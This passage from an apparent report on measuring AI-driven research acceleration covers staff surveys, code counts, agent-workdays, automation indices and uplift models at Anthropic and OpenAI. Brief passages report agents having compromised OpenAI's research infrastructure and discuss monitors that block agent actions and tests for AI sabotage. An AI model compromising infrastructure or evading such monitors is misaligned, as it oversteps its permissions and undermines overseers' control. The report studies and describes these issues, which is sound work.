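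METR made the same judgment about the follow-up. Anthropic spoke only to people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If three people had mistakenly answered "yes" because they imagined too easy a standard, and three others had mistakenly answered "no" because they imagined too hard a one, the follow-up could have corrected only the first three. People may also feel more pressure in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

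One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped the point from its updated review.

METR listed the sample size of 16 as another minor weakness. Even a perfectly worded survey that small can miss a substantial minority. If one in six researchers at the company thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

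Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on its internal use. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the company. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but required no changes.)

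Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had before, but it did not hold those discussions. The initial answers were almost the same for both models, with 5 of 16 people taking replacement seriously for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. Over the same period, the median productivity estimate doubled. Either the replacement question is not sensitive to improvements that matter a great deal in daily work, or the groups were too small to show a change.

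### Which way the errors run

Most of the known errors make productivity estimates too high. People count each extra task as saving the hours it would have taken by hand, and those who like AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. First impressions also tend to be too favorable. In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic mainly followed up claims of success, so it was unlikely to find contributions that people had underrated.

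Working without AI is also becoming harder for staff to imagine. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Someone in that position must either remember how fast they used to work without AI or guess how fast they would work without it now, and the two answers will differ if their skills have faded.

Loyalty to their employer might also lead Anthropic's staff to exaggerate how useful Claude is. They were judging their own company's product, and the August 2025 questionnaire began by asking for their names. When asked whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, staff may instead lean towards answering "no", because a "yes" creates work and delay. Nobody has measured either effect.

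Other errors make the estimates too low. The open-ended top band can hide very large gains, and people who have had a model for only a few weeks may not have learned how to use it well. Staff may leave out benefits that reach them through colleagues. METR points out that even an accurate value multiplier for each employee would miss both changes in how the company is organized and research that AI does by itself. In a company that runs thousands of agents, that omission could become the largest error.

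No standard discount will correct survey results, because people overestimated AI's effect in some trials and underestimated it in others. Surveys have generally found larger gains than field experiments have. However, most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI may explain some of the difference. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure.

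A change between two surveys is easier to trust than the level in either one, if the company asks the same people the same question. If everyone overstates their productivity by half both times, the ratio between the two results is still correct. But the error may grow over time, because people with better models are tempted to do more extra work. Comparisons between models that people have used recently may be easier to answer. For instance, Anthropic asked its staff to compare the last two upgrades, and none of them thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one before it.

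### What a better survey would ask, and whom

METR recommends that companies define the central question carefully, ask about value instead of speed, and survey enough people. For questions about thresholds, it suggests letting respondents enter any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also recommends using neutral wording and reporting what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

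Greenblatt asks companies to publish the exact survey question and how long staff spent on it. If a company thinks its poll mostly reflects staff mood, it should say so or leave the poll out. Greenblatt would also like named leaders, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity. An outside organization could run the survey at several companies, which would make the results comparable and might make staff more candid.

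METR and Greenblatt differ somewhat on whom to ask. METR would prioritize managers and people who study productivity within the company. Managers see what a whole team delivers and have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost, but they may not know how long the work took and may want to justify money already spent. Greenblatt is most interested in employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about forecasting AI, even if they are not typical.

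The low answers from METR's staff, who know these distinctions well, lend some support to Greenblatt's approach. But a small group of specialists can share a mistaken view that a larger random sample would not. A company could survey both groups and publish the results separately. If the specialists gave much lower figures than everyone else, that would suggest many of their colleagues were counting extra tasks at full value.

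METR suggests other ways to make the answers harder to inflate. A company could ask people what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them. It could also ask what the employer would pay, since the employer receives most of the benefit. The survey could include familiar tools, such as the internet or a shared calendar, for comparison. METR would also shorten its own questionnaire, because many respondents found it tiring.

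The most useful addition would be to time some of the respondents. A company could ask its staff for a multiplier, then randomly assign a few of them to do a set task with or without AI. The task would have to be short enough that people agreed to take part, so it would cover only a small part of their job. But the results would show whether AI really speeds up those who report a factor of 4 more than those who report 2, which no survey of AI company staff has yet established.

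## Counting code, experiments and agent activity inside AI companies

AI companies' systems log code changes, experiments on the computing cluster and agent sessions. An analyst can count these records every week without asking anyone to imagine working without AI. It is hard to decide what a higher count means for research.

### How a record becomes an indicator

To report how much of its code AI writes, a company first has to decide which code to count. It could count everything anyone runs, including scripts used once, or only the lines engineers merge into the shared codebase. Then it has to credit each line to a person or an AI. To report growth in code per person, it also needs a rule for which people to include and an earlier period for comparison. Two otherwise identical companies could publish very different figures because they made these choices differently.

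The records also cover different stages of research. Some cover inputs, such as staff hours, agents' running time, and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that developers charge for). Others cover activity, such as code and experiments, or results, such as completed research tasks and, eventually, findings that improve a model. An increase at one stage may not lead to an increase at the next.

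Companies and evaluators use the word "output" differently. In the November part of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, along with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model. In a July note, METR (2026) uses "output" to mean progress in capabilities, which nobody can observe until a new model has them. Counts of code and agent hours are appealing in large part because they are available much sooner.

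### Anthropic's count of code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given estimates of 90% or more, which also count scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its system fails to credit some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include some from automatically generated files.

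Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic were flat from 2021 through 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would make the increase since 2024 more than eightfold, because including 2025 raises the baseline.

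The average also depends on whose code the company counts. Anthropic's text refers to engineers and its chart to code per person, while Kwa describes the same figure as code per contributor. Suppose 100 engineers each merge 100 lines a day, and AI then lets 50 people from other teams merge 10 lines each. The engineers' output is unchanged, but the average per contributor falls from 100 lines to 70. Including occasional contributors can therefore hide growth in the engineers' output.

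The two published figures also provide a rough check on each other. If engineers now merge eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the old total. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they used to, so much of that 20% is probably automatically generated files and uncredited lines from Claude. If Claude's true share were 90%, the remainder would be only 0.8 times the old total.

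Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many believe it was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. To estimate what the increase means for research, Kwa has to assume that new lines are as good and as concise as old ones.

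The share of code is harder to interpret than the amount, as the earlier example of AI writing 90% of the code illustrates. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research still considers AI's share of merged lines worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the speed-up. Redwood Research has guessed that the speed-up at 90% would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. One reader questioned this explanation because the 90% was supposed to cover only code that people commit to the relevant repositories.

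Estimating the work behind each change is an alternative to counting lines. Epoch AI had three models estimate how many hours a person would need for each of about 7,500 pull requests, and used the median of the three answers. It gave the models the title, the description, the number of lines changed in each file, the commit messages and a sample of the code. Epoch AI then divided the hours evenly among the days each contributor worked on the change. A pull request estimated at 12 hours that two people worked on for two days each would add three hours to each of the four contributor-days.

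This method gives little weight to a long file that took no effort. But it counts Cadillac tasks in full, so the result is closer to uplift on new tasks than to value uplift. The models could also overestimate the work if an agent wrote a long, impressive description of a small change.

### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

The September part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the best-known measure of agent activity. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time.

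eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Agents running in parallel all add to the total, as do the subagents that other agents launch. Three agents that run for eight hours overnight and produce nothing usable would count as three agent-workdays. The measure also depends on the speed of the model. If a new model did the same work in half the time, agent-workdays would halve although the company had lost nothing.

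An experiment at Anthropic allows a rough comparison between agent time and human time. AI agents and human researchers worked separately on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week, or roughly 10 workdays between them. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, or 100 eight-hour workdays, using about $18,000 of compute.

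The agents got much further, but they recovered about 1 percentage point per agent-workday, compared with 2.3 points per human workday. If every point is treated as equally hard, an agent-workday was worth less than half a human workday in this case, although the last points may be harder. The ratio would differ for another task or model, so 3.1 agent-workdays cannot be converted into a number of additional researchers. People had also chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

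OpenAI also ranked its researchers by how much they used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000 a day. Spending goes up when people choose a more expensive model or write a task so badly that an agent has to redo it, and it can fall when prices are cut, even if usage stays the same.

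The gap between these two researchers suggests that an average for the whole organization may describe few of its members. If one person in a team of ten ran 22 agents all day and the other nine ran one each, the average would be 3.1. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The company also reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once, but it counts each person's agents at their busiest moment of the day.

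### Experiments and requests for help

Experiments are closer to research findings than agent hours are. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over the period. More compute lets researchers run more experiments even without help from AI.

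Dividing experiments by compute would only partly solve the problem. A team can spend the same compute on one large run or ten small ones, and it does not necessarily learn more from the ten. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. AI's help may therefore cause some of the growth in compute, and dividing by compute would remove that part of its effect.

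The total number of experiments can also hide large changes in their purpose. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Until August 6, most of the chip time for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements, and a count of experiments would include those tests.

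On August 7 OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of Astra's loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using almost three times as many chips as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider who saw only the total would not have noticed the cut to Astra.

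Some activity counts fall as AI gets more useful. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI isn't aware that they have started asking people in another channel instead. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This is good evidence that agents have relieved a particular bottleneck, because researchers who solve a problem with an agent don't need to ask a colleague. But more reliable infrastructure, better documentation or a larger share of experienced staff could also reduce the number of questions.

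Fewer requests between colleagues may have a downside that the count does not measure. An Anthropic employee said that small favors help colleagues stay aware of each other. Claude is faster, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration".

OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents produced by type of work, using a list of AI research activities that Epoch AI modeled on O*NET. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed the list as a way to track automation. Its six phases are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, most of the agents' work was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

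High-level planning still accounted for a very small share of the tokens. This fits OpenAI's account that people set the priorities, but token counts are a poor measure of a decision's importance. An agent might use thousands of tokens to write a script and only a sentence to recommend abandoning a project.

### How often agents complete their tasks

Among OpenAI's September figures, the data on completed tasks come closest to measuring results. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

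Grouping tasks by length helps prevent the common error of mistaking a flat overall success rate for a lack of progress. People give models harder work as they improve, so the overall rate could stay flat even if agents became better at every kind of task. But the success rate can also rise without any change in the model, as researchers learn which tasks agents do well. Tasks whose outcome a classifier can verify may also be more routine than the rest.

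Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or a complete change of approach, which take very different amounts of a person's time. If each task needed two 15-minute interventions, a researcher who did nothing else in an eight-hour day could supervise at most 16 such tasks, no matter how many agents the company had. That limit would rise if people intervened less often, but a drop in interventions could also mean that people had stopped checking the work.

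OpenAI concluded from its measurements that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent interventions are consistent with this definition because it allows for human direction, but they make the milestone less informative about how much time the system saves people.

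Anthropic also publishes a success rate, but it counts a Claude Code session as successful only if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A task that an agent finished after a correction could count as a success at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, so the companies' rates are not comparable.

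Anthropic has also used its session records to test its models' research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

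Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, which strongly favored the models. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore evidence that the models improved from one to the next, but it does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

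### Anthropic's index of automated research

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it together with data on the oversight of agents and the use of compute. The index grades work by how large a part Claude plays in it. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives the results for August 2026:

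- Claude led 26% of the work, which is level AL4 on the scale.
- Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work (AL3 or above).
- Claude did none of the work fully autonomously (AL5).

Claude therefore collaborated without leading on at least 64% of the work. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, an AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research takes, than one that collaborates. The index thus reflects who makes decisions, which lines of code do not, because Claude could write all of a project's code while people made every decision.

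The index's main weakness as a measure of speed is that Claude's share of tasks can rise when the total number of tasks changes. Suppose a company's researchers lead 100 tasks, and Claude then leads 35 more that nobody would have done before. Claude's share is 35/135, or 26%, although people still lead every task they used to. A reader of Redwood Research's essay on Mythos Preview raised the same objection to any measure of the fraction of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company does.

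The share of tasks Claude leads can also greatly understate how much research accelerates, for example if Claude led only a quarter of the tasks but those tasks had been holding up all the others. The share also depends on whether the company weights tasks equally or by time, cost or importance.

An AI judge assigns the grades, so a new judge could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Park notes that outside verification would require a common method for all companies and a check of the judge by a third party or with another company's model. In a simple version of that check, independent researchers would grade a random sample of the same work and compare their grades with the judge's.

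Anthropic's two other measures show how much activity the company has to supervise. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on its most heavily used internal platform. Automated monitors checked all of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. The monitors may still have missed some harmful actions. To find out how many, outsiders would need the monitors' detection rate on known misbehavior.

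Anthropic also categorized its compute use for one week in July. Safety research received 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the portion used for AI-led work. One week is a short sample because a company's compute allocation can change quickly, as OpenAI's chip allocation did that summer.

### Records that could fill the gaps

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, many of which cover things that a count of code misses. One is the capital share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues define as

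compute costs for research / total research spending × 100.

If agents take over work that people used to do, the company should spend relatively more on compute and less on staff. Suppose it spends $800 million on research compute and $200 million on everything else, for a capital share of 80%. A year later it has added agents instead of hiring, and it spends $1.8 billion on compute and the same $200 million on the rest, which raises the share to 90%. But the share would also reach 90% if the company used the same amount of compute and the price rose by 125%, or if it bought the additional compute for one large training run.

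Knowing how the company divides its compute would help separate these cases. If agents inside the company use a growing share, that suggests automation, especially if their use grows faster than customers' use of the same models. Companies already track compute closely for planning, but Chan and colleagues expect them to consider the details highly sensitive.

Tracking how researchers spend their time would show what happens to the hours that AI saves. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, for example as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an agent's work. If coding fell from 50% of the week to 20% while directing and reviewing agents rose from nothing to 30%, researchers would have no more time for choosing experiments, even if the amount of code grew eightfold. The software would not capture thinking done away from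 the computer or the extra mental effort of reviewing unfamiliar code, and staff might object to the surveillance.

| Record | What it could reveal that a count of code cannot | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance | Whether fewer people now do the work, or some gain far more from AI | Hiring budgets, or performance measures that miss important research |
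| Defects in AI-generated code and analyses, grouped by level of review | Whether the additional work is reliable | Better or worse detection, especially if checks suit human errors |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Whether AI helps choose research as well as carry it out | Staff who understate AI's role to protect their reputation |
| Actions that agents may take without approval | How much the company relies on agents to act alone | Changes in written rules that do not match practice |
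| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether research is making models more efficient | Better data or larger training runs |

Headcount is especially easy to misread, because a growing staff is not evidence that AI has had little effect. AI that does most of a job can make the remaining human work more valuable, so a company may hire more researchers until it has automated nearly everything.

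Other proposals repeat methods from earlier sections, such as staff surveys and tests that compare people, AI and teams of both. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies test models for misaligned behavior, test whether their monitors catch an AI that has been told to sabotage research, and record real attempts at subversion. These three measures provide little direct information about speed, but they help in interpreting the other counts, because a sabotaged experiment is still counted as an experiment.

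Even a complete set of records could fail to predict a sudden acceleration. If AI did everything except choose research directions, that task might still limit the pace. Automating it could then speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measured extent of automation. Most of the proposed records also describe automation that has already happened.

### Where individual gains disappear

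In ordinary firms, individual output can grow faster than what a team delivers. In Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms, code grew by 30% and pull requests by 23% after firms adopted agents, but completed tasks grew by at most 12%. Even if tasks grew by the full 12%, each completed task involved about 10% more pull requests (1.23 / 1.12) and 16% more code (1.30 / 1.12). The extra code could have gone into longer solutions, repairs, work nobody had listed as a task, or changes still waiting for other people.

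Code review can easily become a bottleneck. Suppose a hypothetical team's engineers propose 50 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 60. With AI, the engineers propose 100. Output per engineer has doubled, but the team can complete only 60 changes, a gain of 20%, and the queue grows by 40 a week. If reviewers clear the queue by reading less carefully, the number of merged changes also doubles, but more bugs appear later.

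Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. Claude now reviews every proposed change before engineers merge it. In a retrospective test, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. That would save reviewers substantial work, but people or later tests would still have to find the rest. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so choosing among them takes time.

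Data from GitHub show a similar gap at a later stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on successive stages of software production. According to *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), which discusses their study, AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases, the versions that developers make available to users. One release can contain any number of improvements, so this gap does not prove that most of the code was wasted.

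These studies do not cover the stages of an AI company's research between merged code and a better model. Counting the improvements that reach a training run would be more informative than counting code, although a company might have too few of them each month to detect a trend.

### When people are judged by the count

Anthropic does not reward its staff for writing more lines of code. If it did, the count would become less useful, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Lines of code are related to research progress only because of how people normally work, and a reward would encourage them to raise the count with less effort. Agents make this much easier because engineers no longer have to type the lines themselves.

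Every count in this section has its own shortcut:

- For lines of code, people can accept long-winded solutions and leave duplicates in place.
- For pull requests or experiments, they can split one piece of work into several.
- For agent-workdays or spending, they can leave agents running or have them launch unnecessary subagents.
- For interventions, they can stop correcting the agents' work.
- For help requests, managers can discourage questions.

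Companies face similar temptations when they publish the numbers. OpenAI repeated its 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about what businesses can gain from AI, where a larger number is better advertising. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might instead understate automation if it feared government intervention.

A public prediction can also give people a reason to favor one definition of code over another. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Redwood Research later judged the prediction probably false in a straightforward sense, although Amodei seemed to call it "absolutely true". The measured share depends heavily on whether one-off scripts count as code, so the definition has to be fixed before anyone knows which version gives the preferred result.

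A company can reduce these problems by keeping the counts out of performance reviews and pairing each count with a second measure that would get worse if people inflated the first. For example, splitting one experiment into several raises the number of experiments but lowers the share that produce a usable finding. The company can also ask people who don't know the totals to examine a random sample of the work. Outsiders would still need access to the underlying records to check the counts, and they may not be free to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

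## From more code to more research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so an eightfold increase in merged code per person, Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026, does not mean eight times as much research. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa uses the increase to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total effective output. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone was probably more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

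The note presents this as Kwa's own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials of developers, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric. Rush also takes the weaknesses in the data more seriously and gets a much lower figure with slightly different guesses about them.

### A formula for combining code with other work

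A production function is a formula that takes the amounts of several inputs and gives the value of what they produce together. In this case the inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The simplest common version is called Cobb-Douglas:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β).

*Y* is the value of the research, *C* is the amount of code and *N* is the amount of other work. β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Because β is less than 1, each additional line of code adds less value than the one before.

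Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so *N* stays the same while *C* becomes eight times as large. The value of the research then rises by a factor of 8^β. If coding took half of a researcher's time, this is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa uses one half because it was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked, but is quite unsure about it. The uplift would be 1.87 if coding took 30% of the time, 2 if it took exactly one third, and 3.48 if it took 60%. So even if every new line is as good as the old ones, uplift exceeds 2 only if researchers spent more than a third of their time on code.

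### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, written σ, at 1. A more general formula allows any value. Let *c* and *n* be the amounts of code and other work compared with before AI. Then

uplift = [β*c*^ρ + (1 − β)*n*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*c* is 8, but *n* is no longer fixed, because people may move time from one kind of work to the other. Kwa assumes that they divide their time to get the most research value, both before and after AI. For each elasticity, only one coding speed is then consistent with eight times as much code. If coding took half the time before AI, the results are:

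| Elasticity (σ) | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, additional code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers cut coding from 50% to 17% of their time. They still produce eight times as much code because coding has become 23 times faster. Their other work grows by a factor of 0.83 / 0.5 = 1.66. Since ρ is −1, the uplift is 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66) = 2.75.

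At an elasticity of 2, code is a good replacement for other work, so researchers spend most of their time on it. Coding then has to be only 4.8 times faster to give the same output, and researchers do about a third as much other work as before. They gain more from the code but lose more from doing less other work, and the uplift is 2.91.

The close agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that a small change in elasticity has no effect on the estimate when code output has grown by a factor of *e*², or 7.39, which is close to 8. If output had grown 16-fold, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.2 to 4.9. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

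The amount of code people produce is more informative than how much faster they code. It also depends on how much time they chose to spend coding, which in turn depends on how much they valued having more code. If Anthropic had found that coding was eight times faster but had not counted the code, the same range of elasticities would give uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5.

The eightfold increase in code also rules out very low elasticities. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only free the half of the week that used to go to code. Researchers could then double both their other work and their code, but they would have no reason to write eight times as much code. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which puts the elasticity above 0.5. METR estimated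 speed-ups of up to 13 times from its own staff's transcripts, which is consistent with the 23-fold limit.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up a throwaway plotting script more than the code for a large training run. If so, much of the additional code is of the less valuable kind. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, with three assumptions:

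- Coding as a whole still takes half of the working time.
- The two kinds of code replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5.
- The speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so a factor of 27 on one means a factor of 3 on the other.

Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For them to produce eight times as many total lines, AI must make low-stakes code 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Researchers then spend about 26% of their coding time on low-stakes code, but it makes up nearly three quarters of the new lines. Low-stakes code output grows about 12-fold and high-stakes output about fourfold. Because research needs both, the uplift is 2.49 instead of 2.83.

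Kwa considers low-stakes shares from 30% to 90% plausible and reports an uplift of 2.66 at the low end of that range and 2.33 at the high end. The algebra contains an error, though only Claude has checked this. The formulas use the same number for the share of time spent on low-stakes code and for its weight in the production function, but the two are equal only when the share is one half. With weights that fit the stated time shares, the same assumptions give an uplift of 2.40 at a 30% share and 2.76 at a 90% share. The corrected uplift therefore rises with the low-stakes share instead of falling, but every estimate is still above 2.

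### Longer code for the same function

All these results assume that a new line of code does as much as an old one. If AI takes more lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is smaller than eightfold. Kwa looked for evidence in METR's early-2025 trial, using data from the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57).

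Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code. The basic formula then gives an uplift of √4.4, or 2.1, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08. Dividing instead by 2.57, the top of the interval, lowers the basic formula's result to 1.76. Uncertainty about verbosity alone can therefore put the uplift above or below 2.

The trial's figure may reflect more than verbosity, because developers could also do more within a task when they had AI. Becker and colleagues divided lines of code by the hours developers had forecast for each task, and found that this ratio was 47% higher when AI was allowed (*p* = 0.16, so chance could explain the difference). One developer said AI had led to more ambitious work on a task, while another said the scope was fixed. Additional features and tests have some value, so it would be too harsh to treat all the extra lines as padding.

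Newer evidence suggests that the answer depends on which lines a company counts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, report that agents' solutions to a standard set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, are consistently longer than the reference solutions. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined what the additional lines were. They compared successful solutions by 18 recent models with the changes that human developers had made for the same tasks:

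| Lines counted | Agents' lines for each line by developers (median model) |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent changed | 2.33 |
| Everything except test files | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

The figure of 2.33 exaggerates the agents' verbosity because it compares everything they wrote with the developers' source code alone, leaving out the developers' tests. Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, and documentation another 13%. In code alone, most models wrote less than the developers did, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 18% less. The agents' tests were also useful, catching 68% of the small bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the code, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

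To measure how much of the code was necessary, Goel and colleagues removed one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of the agents' code blocks and about 14% of the developers' could each be removed without making the tests fail. Because tests miss some behavior that matters, a further check also counted a block as necessary if it made the program behave more like the developers' version. This lowered the unnecessary share to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. By either measure, the excess is far too small to account for a factor of 1.83.

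These tasks mostly involve small, well-defined changes to Python projects, and the study left out failed attempts. Agents do worse the longer they build on their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents extend the same programs over a series of stages and measured how much of the code was redundant. The redundant share was higher than in a sample of maintained human projects and grew faster as the work continued. Better instructions improved the code at the start but did not stop the decline.

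Studies of other kinds of code also disagree about how verbose AI-written code is. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) finds that in projects where an agent was the first AI tool, lines added rose by 77% and commits by 36%, which is about 30% more lines per commit. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) finds that AI-written files have more comments but less duplication, with 14% of lines duplicated compared with 28% in human-written files. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that individual Python functions by older models were much shorter than human ones. By contrast, *Refine After Generation* (2026) reports that fixes from several earlier agents changed 242% more lines on average than the reference fixes, and that a tool could cut the excess to 4% without losing correct solutions. Verbosity evidently differs so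 much between models and settings that none of these figures can substitute for Anthropic's.

Kwa's best argument against a large verbosity factor is the timing of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and people have the impression that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced, so the growth from 2.5 to 8 is probably mostly real. Even if the first 2.5-fold increase were all padding, a 3.2-fold increase would remain, for an uplift of √3.2, or 1.79. Kwa acknowledges that people may have stopped reading the code as it multiplied, which would weaken the argument because unread code could become longer even with the same model.

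### Code that does little for research

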